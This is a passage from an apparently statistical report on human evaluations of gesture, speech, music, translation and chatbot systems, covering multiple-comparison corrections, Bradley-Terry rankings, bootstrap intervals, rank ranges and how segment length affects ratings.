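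The scores are more informative than the counts. Human motion received a median human-likeness rating of 71 out of 100. Two entries came close, with medians of 69 and 65, while the other synthetic systems ranged from 9 to 51. No system came close to human motion on fit to speech, where human motion averaged 0.81, the best entry 0.39, and the other synthetic systems between −0.02 and 0.27.

### Pairs near the threshold

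A reader can test individual pairs in the speech study using only the published averages and their 95% confidence intervals. SJ scored 0.27 ± 0.06 and SK scored 0.18 ± 0.06. Dividing the half-width of each interval by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.031 for each score. The standard error of the difference is √(0.031² + 0.031²) = 0.043, so SJ's lead of 0.09 is about 2.1 standard errors, which gives p ≈ 0.038. The lead is significant without correction but not after BH correction, where the cutoff is 0.027.

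SF scored 0.20 ± 0.06 and SH scored 0.09 ± 0.07. Their standard errors are 0.031 and 0.036, and the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.047, so p ≈ 0.019. The difference is significant under BH but not under Holm, which stops at the 42nd smallest p-value because that value, 0.0012, is above its threshold of 0.0008. Calculating from the raw counts changes the two p-values slightly, to 0.036 and 0.022, but doesn't change either conclusion.

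| Pair | Scores | p-value from raw counts | Uncorrected | BH | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJ and SK | 0.27 and 0.18 | 0.036 | significant | no | no |
| SL and SC | 0.05 and −0.02 | 0.033 | significant | no | no |
| BM and SA | 0.20 and 0.11 | 0.025 | significant | significant | no |
| SF and SH | 0.20 and 0.09 | 0.022 | significant | significant | no |
| SF and SL | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.0005 | significant | significant | significant |

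BM leads SA by about as much as SJ leads SK, but only BM's lead is significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Raters chose one of the two extreme answers 35% of the time for SK, compared with 23% for BM and SA. A higher share of extreme answers increases the standard error, which weakens the test.

Whether SF's advantage over SH is significant also depends on which other systems are included. Of the 56 differences that were significant under BH, 38 involved human motion, the best entry (SG) or the worst (SC). Removing those three sources leaves a family of 66 pairs, of which 14 differ significantly under BH, compared with 18 when all 15 sources are included. SF's advantage over SH is one of the four differences that lose significance, although neither system's ratings have changed. Under Holm, only five of the same 66 pairs differ significantly when all 15 sources are included.

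The choice of correction may matter less than the accuracy of the standard errors. The t-tests treat about 1,800 responses per system as independent, even though the responses cover only 41 segments and each rater gave many of them. If the true standard errors are 1.33 times the printed ones, BH finds 42 significant pairs instead of 56. Camp and colleagues found that repeated comparison tests at Google varied 1.7 times as much as the ordinary formula predicted. With that factor, about 36 pairs would remain. The gesture contest may have had less clustering than Google's tests, but even a factor of 1.33 removes 14 pairs, compared with the two that BH removed.

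### Tests against chance

Kucherenko and colleagues also tested whether each system's score differed from zero, without correcting these tests. In the speech study, 12 of the 14 synthetic systems scored above chance, and all 12 remain significant under both BH and Holm.

In the partner study, five of the 14 synthetic systems differed from chance. SA, SL and BD scored above zero, while SG and SH scored below it. The table lists them in order of p-value, with the BH thresholds for a family of 14 tests.

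| System | Score | p-value from raw counts | BH threshold | Significant after BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SH | −0.21 | below 0.000001 | 0.0036 | yes |
| SA | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.0071 | yes |
| SL | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.0107 | no |
| BD | 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.0143 | no |
| SG | −0.09 | 0.024 | 0.0179 | no |

Only SH and SA remain significant, and Holm keeps the same two. The published averages and intervals give the same result, but they are rounded too coarsely to be reliable here. SA's 0.09 ± 0.06 could be rounded from anything between 0.085 ± 0.065 and 0.095 ± 0.055, which correspond to p-values of about 0.010 and 0.0007. Depending on the unrounded values, BH could have kept anywhere from one to five systems, so the raw counts are needed.

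The results also depend on which tests are corrected together. If the test of human motion against chance is added to the other 14, SL's threshold rises to 0.0133, just above its p-value of 0.0131. Nobody doubted that raters could recognise matched human motion, but adding that test makes the result for one more synthetic system significant. Under Holm, adding it makes no difference.

Kucherenko and colleagues defend the uncorrected result by arguing that luck alone is very unlikely to make five of 14 systems differ significantly from chance. The arithmetic supports them. If all 14 were at chance and the tests were independent, the expected number of false positives would be 0.7, and the probability of five or more would be about 0.04%. SH's result is extreme enough to rule out by itself that all 14 were at chance, but even without SH, the probability of four or more false positives among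 the remaining 13 is only 0.3%.

This argument applies to the group, though, and does not show which systems respond to the partner. BH assesses the systems individually, and the other three narrowly miss significance. All five would be significant if the organisers had accepted a false discovery rate of 7% instead of 5%. It is reasonable to believe that most of the five differ from chance without being confident about SL, BD or SG in particular.

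Both calculations assume independent responses. The systems shared the same raters and the same 29 segments, so false positives could cluster. If the true standard errors were a third larger, only SH would remain significant under BH, and raters liked SH's motion less when it was responding to the right partner. Kucherenko and colleagues could not tell how much of this result came from SH itself and how much from the artificial conversations in the test. The evidence is therefore strong that some system's motion depends on the partner, but much weaker that any system benefits from this.

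Correction matters especially for these tests because some of the null hypotheses may be exactly true. A system that ignores the partner, such as BM, has a true score of zero, and BM scored −0.01.

Kucherenko and colleagues also note that BD differed significantly from chance "as hoped", while BM did not. This does not show that BD did better than BM. A direct test of the difference between their scores, 0.07 and −0.01, gives p = 0.053, which is not significant even without correction.

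### Corrections in speech and music evaluations

Outside the gesture contests, *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) is one of the few papers to print raw and corrected p-values side by side. Its 24 tests concern the accuracy of language models that accept speech, not raters' preferences, but the correction works the same way. One effect for a Gemini 3.1 model was 3.0 percentage points (raw p = 0.059), and one for a Gemini 3.8 model was −0.6 points (raw p = 0.73). After Holm correction, both p-values are 1.0. Holm multiplies the smallest of the 24 p-values by 24, the next smallest by 23 and so on, and caps the results at 1. A reader who saw only the corrected p-values could not tell that the first effect had narrowly missed significance before correction and that there was hardly any evidence for the second.

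Other papers use much smaller families. *Dasheng AudioGen* (2026), which introduces a system that generates audio scenes from text, had people rate the new system, a rival pipeline and real recordings. It applied the Holm correction to the three pairwise comparisons separately for each combination of rating question and sound category. The smallest p-value in each block of three comparisons therefore only has to be 0.017 or less to count as significant. This suits a reader interested in one category, but with ten independent blocks and no real differences, the risk of at least one false positive could reach 40%.

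Some papers do not mention correction. In *Almoclips*, Go, Han and colleagues (2025) had 111 people rate 991 clips from six text-to-music systems for how pleasant and how arousing they sounded. The two commercial systems, Suno and Udio, differed significantly from the four open-source ones in pleasantness, with no significant differences within either group. Six systems form 15 pairs, which makes 30 comparisons over the two scales, and the article names no correction for them. It marks significant differences with stars, and three stars mean a p-value below 0.001. Any difference with three stars would pass Bonferroni even over all 30 tests, where the threshold is 0.0017, but one with a single star might not. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) recommends that researchers either correct for the number of comparisons or state that they did not.

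Speech researchers often worry that correction is too strict. Cooper and colleagues (2025) warn that Bonferroni can hide real differences, citing an analysis of the 2023 Blizzard Challenge for French speech. The challenge had 18 teams and two baselines (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023, *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023*). Twenty synthesisers form 190 pairs, so Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.00026 or less, and detecting a given difference with 80% power takes about 2.6 times as many judgments as in a single test.

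The gesture data support the warning for Holm but not for BH. Holm removes 17 of the 58 uncorrected differences in fit to speech, and BH keeps 15 of those 17. If the standard errors are right, BH should produce on average no more than about three false positives among the 56 differences it keeps, so most of the 15 that Holm alone removes are probably real.

The organisers of the Blizzard Challenge also reduced the number of comparisons. After 361 listeners rated speech quality in a first round, the best systems went into a second test with side-by-side ratings. For the main task, each page of this test had three entries, one baseline and the original recording. These five sources form 10 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005. However, the second test reused sentences from the first, so a system that reached the second test partly because those sentences suited it kept that advantage.

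### Significant differences are not transitive

Two systems can differ significantly from each other even when neither differs significantly from a third. In the 2023 speech study, SJ scored 0.27, BM 0.20 and SI 0.16. SJ and BM did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), and neither did BM and SI (p = 0.24), but SJ was significantly better than SI, even after BH correction (p = 0.007).

SJ can be significantly better than SI even though neither differs significantly from BM. A difference between two of these systems has a standard error of about 0.04, so it has to be around 0.09 to pass BH. SJ leads BM by 0.07 and BM leads SI by 0.04, which are both too small to pass, but SJ leads SI by 0.11, which is large enough. These results seem contradictory only if "not significantly different" is taken to mean "equal". The data are compatible with SJ being better than BM and BM being better than SI.

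When many systems have similar scores, it is common for two systems to differ significantly from each other while neither differs significantly from a third. The speech study contains 59 such groups of three under Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction. These groups can mislead readers when developers choose which comparisons to report. SI's developers could truthfully report no significant difference from BM, and BM's developers could report none from SJ. A reader who combined the two reports would conclude that SI matches SJ, although the study found a significant difference between them.

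The choice of correction changes which groups show this pattern. Under Holm, SJ's lead over SI is no longer significant, so SJ, BM and SI are in a three-way tie. SJ is still significantly better than SA, but SE, which scored 0.16, does not differ significantly from either SJ or SA.

Kucherenko and colleagues drew the results of the 2020 contest as a row of ellipses, one for each source of motion, ordered from worst to best. Two ellipses overlap if the sources did not differ significantly. One ellipse can overlap two others that do not overlap each other, so the drawing can show a source that did not differ significantly from either neighbour even though the neighbours differed significantly from each other. A numbered list cannot show this, because giving the middle source the same rank as both neighbours would also give the neighbours the same rank as each other.

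## From pairwise results to a ranking

The row of ellipses from the 2020 gesture contest shows which systems differ, but most readers want a list with one number per system. Preference votes do not supply that number directly, because each vote records only which of two outputs won, and many pairs of systems may never have been compared directly. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025) surveyed 26 recent gesture models in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* and found direct comparisons for only 19 of the 325 possible pairs. Many leaderboards fill such gaps with the Bradley-Terry model.

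### One strength for each system

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a single strength, and the difference in strength between two systems predicts how often one beats the other. Developers usually express the strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two systems' ratings. If the ratings are equal, each system is predicted to win half the time. The predicted win rate for the higher-rated system is 55% with a lead of 35 points, 60% with 70 points, 76% with 200 points and 91% with 400 points. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change them. Developers fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average to 1,000, so a rating of 1,100 on one leaderboard can't be compared directly with 1,100 on another.

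Suppose raters compare three systems, with 100 votes for each pair. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by 75 to 25. In total, A wins 135 comparisons, B wins 100 and C wins 65. The best-fitting ratings make each system's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Ratings | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 1,086 and 1,000 | 62.1% |
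| B over C | 60% | 1,000 and 914 | 62.1% |
| A over C | 75% | 1,086 and 914 | 72.9% |

A's predicted wins are 62.1 + 72.9 = 135, as they should be. The 60–40 result by itself would put A 70 points above B. The fitted lead is 86 points because A also did better against C than B did. This indirect evidence reduces the standard error of A's lead over B from about 35 points to 30, as much as about 40 more direct votes would.

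The gain depends on the assumption that one number describes each system. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 60 to 40, the model would rate all three at 1,000 and predict a 50% win rate for every pair. A developer can check the assumption by comparing predicted and observed win rates before publishing a ranking.

### Bootstrap intervals

Some researchers calculate Elo ratings by updating them after each vote, which makes the result depend on the order of the votes. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) ranks 12 music generators and a set of existing recordings this way, averaging the ratings over 10,000 shuffles of the votes to remove the effect of order. The paper calls these ratings bootstrapped, but every shuffle contains the same votes, so the spread between shuffles does not measure how much the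 ratings would change with new listeners.

A true bootstrap draws votes with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst refits the model to each resampled dataset and takes the middle 95% of the resulting ratings as the interval. Drawing single votes treats them as independent, the error that made Google's ordinary intervals too narrow. Suppose ten raters each cast ten votes between A and B, and six always choose A while four always choose B. Resampling votes gives A's 60% win rate a standard error of 5 percentage points. Resampling whole raters, with all their votes, gives 15 points, because each rater always votes the same way and the 100 votes amount to only ten independent observations.

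Votes can cluster more by text description than by rater. In the music study, each listener answered only three preference questions, but the 7,800 preference votes covered 100 text descriptions. Each clip appeared in 12 comparisons, so a clip that happened to turn out well could win 12 votes for its model. For this study, the analyst should resample descriptions. The fitted strengths imply that Suno v3.5 beats Suno v3 about 56% of the time, a lead of roughly 2.5 standard errors if all votes are independent. If clustering made the true standard error a third larger, the lead would not be significant.

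### The BEAT2 benchmark

Nagy and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to compare six gesture models with one another and with motion capture (recorded human movement). The models' developers generated motion for speech from BEAT2, a widely used dataset, and retrained their systems where necessary. Raters on Prolific watched two silent clips at a time and answered the question "In which video does the character gesture more like a real person?" They could choose a clear or slight preference for either clip, or a tie. The analysis excluded anyone who failed one of four attention checks.

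The benchmark collected more than 16,000 votes from over 600 people, but about half came from a separate study of whether gestures fit the speech, which ranked the models differently. The realism study had 336 raters who each cast up to 25 votes, or at most 8,400 in total.

Earlier papers had reported that all six models came close to human motion. In its user study, for example, DiffuseStyleGesture scored about 4.1 out of 5 and human motion 4.2. On BEAT2, motion capture was rated 1,133, ConvoFusion 1,102, RAG-Gesture 1,088, HoloGest 1,084 and Semantic Gesticulator 1,070. Under the formula, these four models would win between 41% and 46% of comparisons with motion capture, while AMUSE (824) and DiffuseStyleGesture (701) would win only 14% and 8%. Adapting these last two models to the new data may explain some of their deficit. AMUSE, for instance, can generate only ten seconds of motion,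 so its developers had to blend two clips for longer segments.

The projected win rates depend on how strongly raters preferred each system, as well as how many preferred it. Nagy and colleagues counted a clear preference as two wins, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win for each side. If 50 people slightly prefer A, 40 clearly prefer B and ten see no difference, B gets 85 of the 140 wins, or 61%, although more people chose A.

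Nagy and colleagues conclude that BEAT2 has become saturated for motion realism, because four models perform comparably. ConvoFusion's projected win rate of 45.5% is 4.5 percentage points below an even split. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,000 independent votes (7.85 × 0.25 / 0.045² = 969), while 242 are enough for Semantic Gesticulator's 41%. Spread evenly over the 21 pairs, the realism votes come to 400 per pair, enough to detect a win rate of 43% or lower. With seven evenly matched systems, indirect comparisons would make 400 votes per pair as informative as about 1,400 direct votes, but they add less here because lopsided pairs carry little information. Among the four comparable models, RAG-Gesture's four-point rating lead over HoloGest corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%, which would take about 59,000 votes to detect.

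### What the extra votes resolved

Nagy and colleagues later added a seventh model, Seamless, and raised the total to 20,000 votes. The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* gives the new ratings with 95% intervals. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives the ranks that remain possible for each condition after Holm-corrected tests of all 28 pairs, using standard errors derived from those intervals.

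| Condition | First rating | New rating | 95% interval | Projected win rate against motion capture | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 1,133 | 1,118 | 1,100–1,136 | – | 1–2 |
| Seamless | – | 1,112 | 1,094–1,130 | 49% | 1–3 |
| ConvoFusion | 1,102 | 1,084 | 1,071–1,097 | 45% | 2–5 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1,088 | 1,066 | 1,052–1,080 | 43% | 3–6 |
| HoloGest | 1,084 | 1,064 | 1,049–1,078 | 42% | 3–6 |
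| Semantic Gesticulator | 1,070 | 1,056 | 1,042–1,070 | 41% | 4–6 |
| AMUSE | 824 | 818 | 785–849 | 15% | 7 |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 701 | 684 | 641–723 | 8% | 8 |

Ratings average 1,000 in both rounds, so adding a strong system lowers the others' ratings by about 16 points. This explains motion capture's 15-point drop, so the drop does not mean that motion capture got worse. The gaps between ratings matter, and motion capture's lead over ConvoFusion barely changed, from 31 points to 34.

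With the new data, motion capture is significantly ahead of all four models that had seemed comparable to it, so "saturated" can only mean that the remaining gap is small. ConvoFusion is also ahead of Semantic Gesticulator, though the difference is barely significant after Holm correction. RAG-Gesture, HoloGest and Semantic Gesticulator are still within ten points of one another, and the differences between them are not significant.

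Nagy and colleagues write that Seamless matched motion capture. Seamless trails motion capture by 6 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from a 19-point lead to a 31-point deficit, the same deficit ConvoFusion had in the first round. Detecting a true difference of 6 points would take about 25,000 independent votes.

These calculations assume that the published intervals are right. The supplement describes the method as resampling individual votes in one passage and test-takers in another. If the researchers resampled votes, the true intervals are probably wider than the published ones. The intervals for AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture are wider than those for the other models because the researchers stopped collecting votes early on pairs with a clear winner.

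### Overlapping intervals and possible ranks

Two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Seamless and ConvoFusion overlap from 1,094 to 1,097, but the difference of 28 points between the systems has a standard error of about 11, which gives p = 0.013.

For two independent ratings, each with a standard error of s, the 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s. A test of the difference at the 5% level needs a gap of only 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s, because the two errors are unlikely to both be large and in opposite directions. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is therefore like testing at a significance level of about 0.006. Non-overlapping intervals are usually good evidence of a difference, but two ratings can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

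Ratings on one leaderboard are not fully independent either, because each is a position relative to the others. In the three-system example, combining the separate standard errors of A and B gives a standard error of 24 points for their difference, but the correct figure is 30. The error shrinks as the number of systems grows. With the eight conditions of the gesture benchmark it is about 7%, which is still enough to change whether ConvoFusion's win over Semantic Gesticulator is significant after multiple-comparison correction. An analyst with the raw votes can avoid the problem by calculating the difference between the two systems' ratings in each bootstrap dataset and taking the interval from those differences.

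A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. Systems with similar ratings therefore get wide rank ranges even when their ratings look precise. RAG-Gesture's rating interval is only 28 points wide on a leaderboard that spans more than 400, but its rank could be anywhere from third to sixth, which a table listing it only as fourth would not show.

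Readers of a leaderboard rely on all its intervals at once, so the intervals also need correcting for multiple comparisons. If eight 95% intervals were independent, the chance that all of them contained the true ratings would be 0.95^8, or 66%. Simultaneous intervals raise that chance to 95%, which for eight ratings means making each interval about 40% wider. The equivalent for ranks is correcting the tests of all pairs, as in the table above. Without the correction, Seamless would have a range of 1–2 instead of 1–3, and ConvoFusion 3–4 instead of 2–5.

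### Clusters in translation campaigns

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's annual competition, publishes rank ranges and groups systems into clusters. In 2025 it had professional translators and other bilingual annotators evaluate up to 21 translations of the same texts in each of 16 language pairs, usually including one by a human. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the procedure:

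1. Sort the systems by average score.
2. Compare systems with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 0.05 level.
3. Starting from each system's own position, extend its range up and down the list until it meets a significantly different system.
4. Draw a line between two clusters wherever no system's range crosses it.

Systems in the same cluster can still differ significantly. For Czech to Ukrainian, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.9 out of 100, GPT-4.1 scored 92.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 91.8. Their rank ranges were 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Gemini was significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but neither differed significantly from GPT-4.1, which links all three into one winning cluster.

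Such links can form long chains. For English to Korean, where scores are penalties for errors and zero is perfect, one cluster stretches from fourth place to sixteenth. GPT-4.1 is at the top with a score of −3.3 and a range of 4–6, and Gemma-3-12B is at the bottom with −5.9 and a range of 13–16. A reader who saw only the cluster would miss this clear difference. A line between clusters is more informative, because systems on opposite sides have ranges that don't overlap.

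The ranges are somewhat too narrow. The search stops at the nearest significant difference, even if a system further along the list is not significantly different. Nineteen systems form 171 pairs, and testing each at the 0.05 level will also produce some false boundaries. The tests account for variation between passages but not between annotators. Kocmi and colleagues list 40 annotators for English to Japanese but only one each for Czech to German and English to Czech. For those two language pairs, another annotator's scores might have produced different boundaries.

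Researchers sometimes judge an evaluation method by the number of clusters it separates systems into. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports seven clusters with its method and six for the same systems with the error-marking method that WMT mostly uses, and presents this as better discrimination. It may be, but standard errors that are too small would also produce more clusters. Finding the same seven clusters with new annotators and texts would be stronger evidence.

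WMT has since changed its approach. In the 2026 programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, the new findings are titled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Annotators in a contrastive evaluation see several translations side by side, and a dynamic evaluation assigns more of the judgments to the leading systems.

### How often a ranking repeats

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an evaluation design by how likely a repeat of the study is to produce the same ranking. They found that rankings of translation systems were more stable when the same rater scored every system's version of a document.

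This probability can be low even when each pair is fairly likely to be ordered correctly. Suppose three systems are equally spaced, with a true gap between neighbours of one standard error of a difference. A study would order any two neighbours correctly 84% of the time but all three systems only 69% of the time, and two such studies would produce the same complete order about half the time. With gaps of 2.8 standard errors, which give 80% power for each pair of neighbours, the order would almost always repeat, but in a third or more of studies at least one of the two differences would not be significant.

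Developers rarely run a study twice, so many estimate how stable a ranking is by ranking the systems again on part of the data. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated ten English-to-Japanese translations of each of 97 passages, seeing one, two, three or four at a time. On average, the ranking from a random part of the data disagreed with the full ranking on about 10% of the 45 pairs of systems. As with the subsets of Blizzard Challenge listeners, this probably understates how much two separate studies would disagree.

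The four versions of the study are more like real repeats, although the change in format could also have affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro led another system, Algharb, by 0.3 points out of 100 when annotators saw one translation at a time. It trailed by 0.8 with two on the screen, then led by 0.6 with three and by 0.1 with four. First place changed twice, but 97 passages were too few to reliably detect differences this small. Another system, Laniqo, came last in all four versions.

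### Ranks in chatbot arenas

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. For a long time, it set a model's rank to one more than the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Applied to the extended gesture results, this rule puts motion capture and Seamless joint first, ConvoFusion second, RAG-Gesture and HoloGest joint third, and Semantic Gesticulator fourth. Semantic Gesticulator ranks fourth despite having only the sixth-highest rating because the rule reports the best rank the intervals allow and leaves out the worst.

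Some leaderboards now publish both ends. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed how it calculates these intervals in October 2026. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, each model's interval now includes the uncertainty in every other model's rating. In the three-system example, treating the ratings of B and C as known would reduce the standard error of A's lead over B from 30 points to 26. The company also simulates the whole leaderboard to find each model's range of ranks. Such a simulation typically draws a plausible rating for every model, sorts the ratings, and repeats this thousands of times. For single genres, the company still derives the range of ranks from each model's own interval.

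The top rank on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes, even when tens of thousands have been cast. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched Chatbot Arena data for the votes with the most influence on the ranking. Removing two of these, out of about 57,000 votes in total (0.003%), changed which model came first.

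The two leading models were practically tied, as any interval would have shown, so this is less serious than it sounds. But even significant leads can depend on a small share of votes. In a direct comparison with n votes, a lead becomes significant at about 1.96 × √n votes, and removing that many of the winner's votes erases it. That is 6% of 1,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million. Ordinary intervals account for the chance of drawing one set of honest voters instead of another, but not for careless or dishonest votes. As an arena collects more votes, a smaller share of bad ones could decide a close result.

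### Publishing the best of many variants

Intervals also assume that a developer did not choose which result to publish after seeing the scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had chosen results this way on Chatbot Arena. The site let developers test unreleased models privately, and the paper identified 27 variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains an advantage over one that submits a single model. The arena's operators replied that any developer could ask for such tests, and that it was not unfair if some chose to run more than others.

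The advantage exists even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true rating of 1,200 and receives about 1,200 votes against opponents with precisely known ratings, which gives a standard error of 10 points. On average, a single variant will score 1,200, the best of ten about 1,215, and the best of 27 about 1,220. A single variant's 95% interval misses its true rating 5% of the time, but the interval around the best of 27 lies entirely above the true rating about half the time.

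The bootstrap cannot correct this, because it resamples only the votes for the published variant, not those for the other 26. Collecting more votes in the private tests would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it. Equal access to private testing, the operators' main defence, makes the competition fairer between companies that use it equally, but every published score would then be too high.

If the variants really differ, choosing the best one is also ordinary product development, and part of its lead is real, though selection exaggerates it. The developer or the arena can estimate the real part by discarding the votes that led to the choice and rating the chosen variant again with new votes. If the arena keeps the old votes and they make up a quarter of the total, about a quarter of the exaggeration remains.

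## How segment length changes what raters reward

The same systems might rank differently if raters saw or heard longer segments. If a gesture system produces convincing motion but repeats the same arm sweep every 15 seconds, a rater can't notice the repetition in a 10-second segment but probably will in a 40-second one. Longer segments can also reveal music that loses its opening theme, a translation that changes a character's name halfway through, and speech whose intonation restarts with every sentence.

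Length also affects precision, because raters get through fewer long segments in an hour. More judgments can make up for the lost precision, but if the clips last only ten seconds, no number of judgments will show what raters think of 40-second clips.

### What longer segments cost

Suppose a developer can pay for 20 hours (72,000 seconds) of rating time. Raters play one output each from systems A and B, then take five seconds to choose. A judgment therefore takes 25 seconds with ten-second segments and 85 seconds with 40-second segments. The table treats judgments as independent and also includes a row for three-minute music tracks.

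| Segment length | Time per judgment | Judgments in 20 hours | Smallest detectable preference | Power if 53% truly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25 seconds | 2,880 | 52.6% | 90% |
| 40 seconds | 85 seconds | 847 | 54.8% | 42% |
| 3 minutes | 365 seconds | 197 | 60.0% | 13% |

The last column assumes that length doesn't change what raters prefer. If 40-second segments reveal A's repetitions and the preference for B rises from 53% to 56%, the longer segments have 94% power. In general, B's margin above 50% has to be about 1.8 times as large at 40 seconds as at ten to give the same power. If B leads at ten seconds and A leads at 40, collecting more judgments of ten-second segments only makes the developer more confident in a result that doesn't hold for longer outputs.

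Longer segments may also make each judgment more or less noisy. In a rating study of ten-second clips with the item×system variance of 0.10 used earlier, switching to 40-second passages would cut that variance to 0.025 if a system's quality varied independently between ten-second stretches and raters averaged them. That would make up for having a quarter as many passages, but stretches of the same passage usually resemble one another, so the real gain is smaller. A rater's own inconsistency doesn't shrink with longer clips, and it may grow if attention wanders. Long segments also leave room for fewer distinct excerpts, and Ens and Pasquier found in *Improved Listening Experiment Design for Generative Systems* that distinct excerpts are an important source of power in music studies.

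### How gesture researchers choose segments

Large gesture evaluations use segments of about ten seconds. For the 2023 contest, Kucherenko and colleagues aimed for 8 to 10 seconds and ended up with 41 segments of 7 to 13 seconds, cut from recordings of about a minute each. They looked for roughly complete phrases in which the agent was the active speaker.

For the BEAT2 benchmark, Nagy and colleagues chose 108 segments of 7 to 12 seconds, each containing one or more complete sentences. They set these limits after an informal trial in which they watched clips of every speaker. Segments shorter than 7 seconds too often contained no gestures. Segments longer than 12 seconds were hard to watch closely throughout, or varied so much in quality that they were hard to give a single rating.

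These practical reasons are sensible, but they are not evidence of how length affects the ranking. Uneven quality is also something a longer segment would reveal. A system that moves well for ten seconds and then freezes is worse than one that keeps moving well, even if raters find this awkward to express in one answer.

Other selection rules can matter as much as length. Both teams rejected segments in which the recorded human motion had serious faults, which probably raises the score of human motion above what a random sample would give. Nagy and colleagues also found that about 59% of their segments fully contained a gesture that conveys meaning rather than only following the rhythm of speech. This is far more than the natural frequency of such gestures would suggest, although the team had not selected for them. A system that specialises in meaningful gestures therefore has more chances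 to show its strength than it would in ordinary conversation.

The choice of segment length can favour some systems. Entrants to the benchmark normally supplied continuous motion for whole recordings, but AMUSE could generate only ten seconds at a time. For longer segments, its developers blended successive clips that overlapped by two seconds. According to Nagy and colleagues, the resulting breaks in the motion affected AMUSE's scores on automatic measures. AMUSE would have needed no blending if segments had been limited to ten seconds, but several joins in every clip if they had lasted 30 seconds.

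Blending may explain only part of AMUSE's poor result. Because the benchmark's votes are public, researchers could check this by comparing how often AMUSE won on segments shorter and longer than ten seconds.

Some gesture studies use much longer clips. In *A conversational gesture synthesis system based on emotions and semantics*, Hoang-Minh (2026) used clips of 11 to 51 seconds, with an average of 31.6, reasoning that longer clips show more clearly whether gestures stay consistent. The study did not test this assumption against short clips. On a five-point scale for human-likeness, synthetic motion scored 4.11 and recorded motion 4.15.

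It is unclear which model received the 4.11. Hoang-Minh attributes it to a new model but also writes that the human study left that model out and that the article reuses ratings of DiffuseStyleGesture. If the score belongs to DiffuseStyleGesture, it contrasts sharply with that system's last place on BEAT2. But the two evaluations differed in recordings and response formats as well as clip length, so the contrast provides no evidence about whether raters judge synthetic motion more harshly in short clips.

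### Sentences and paragraphs of speech

*Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) tested length more directly. Crowdsourced raters scored the naturalness of speech from 103 news paragraphs, which averaged three sentences each. Some raters heard whole paragraphs and others heard the same sentences one at a time. The human reader scored slightly higher on paragraphs than on isolated sentences, while the synthetic voice scored lower, so the gap between them widened. Because the experiment included only one synthesiser, it could not show whether length changes how rival synthesisers rank.

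Clark and colleagues suggest that raters may judge a paragraph by its worst moment, or that listening for longer is more demanding and lowers scores. In either case, longer paragraphs should score lower, but the correlation between a paragraph's score and its number of sentences was only −0.02. A better explanation is that the voice generated each sentence without any information about the one before, so even a two-sentence paragraph could contain an awkward transition. If a newer system plans whole paragraphs, raters could reward it for doing so only in the longer test.

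Noise in the ratings could explain Clark and colleagues' second finding, that sentence scores are bad predictors of paragraph scores. The average score of a paragraph's sentences had a correlation of just 0.30 with the score of the whole paragraph, but each score was an average of only eight ratings, and noise in both scores lowers the correlation. If quality varies between sentences with a variance of 0.10, single ratings have an error variance of 0.80, and the true quality of a three-sentence paragraph is exactly the average of its sentences, the expected correlation is about 0.35. The observed 0.30 is therefore compatible with raters averaging the sentences. The stronger evidence that raters judge paragraphs differently is that the synthetic voice's score fell while the human reader's rose.

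Clark and colleagues also had raters listen to one or two sentences as context and score only what came next. The context could raise or lower scores substantially. In dialogues, synthetic replies scored between 3.8 and 4.0 by themselves and between 4.3 and 4.4 after another synthetic voice, while recorded replies stayed between 4.6 and 4.7. In the news material, the same synthetic sentences scored lower after a human reader than with no context.

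The question changed along with the context, so these results can't be attributed to context alone. Raters scored isolated sentences for naturalness and sentences in context for appropriateness, and a synthetic sentence may seem an appropriate continuation of synthetic speech because the two sound alike. In one comparison that kept the question the same, the score fell significantly when raters scored two synthetic sentences after the context instead of one. Adding a second sentence of context made no significant difference. A developer comparing synthesisers in context also has to decide whether each one should follow its own speech or a shared recording, since a mediocre voice could benefit from following itself.

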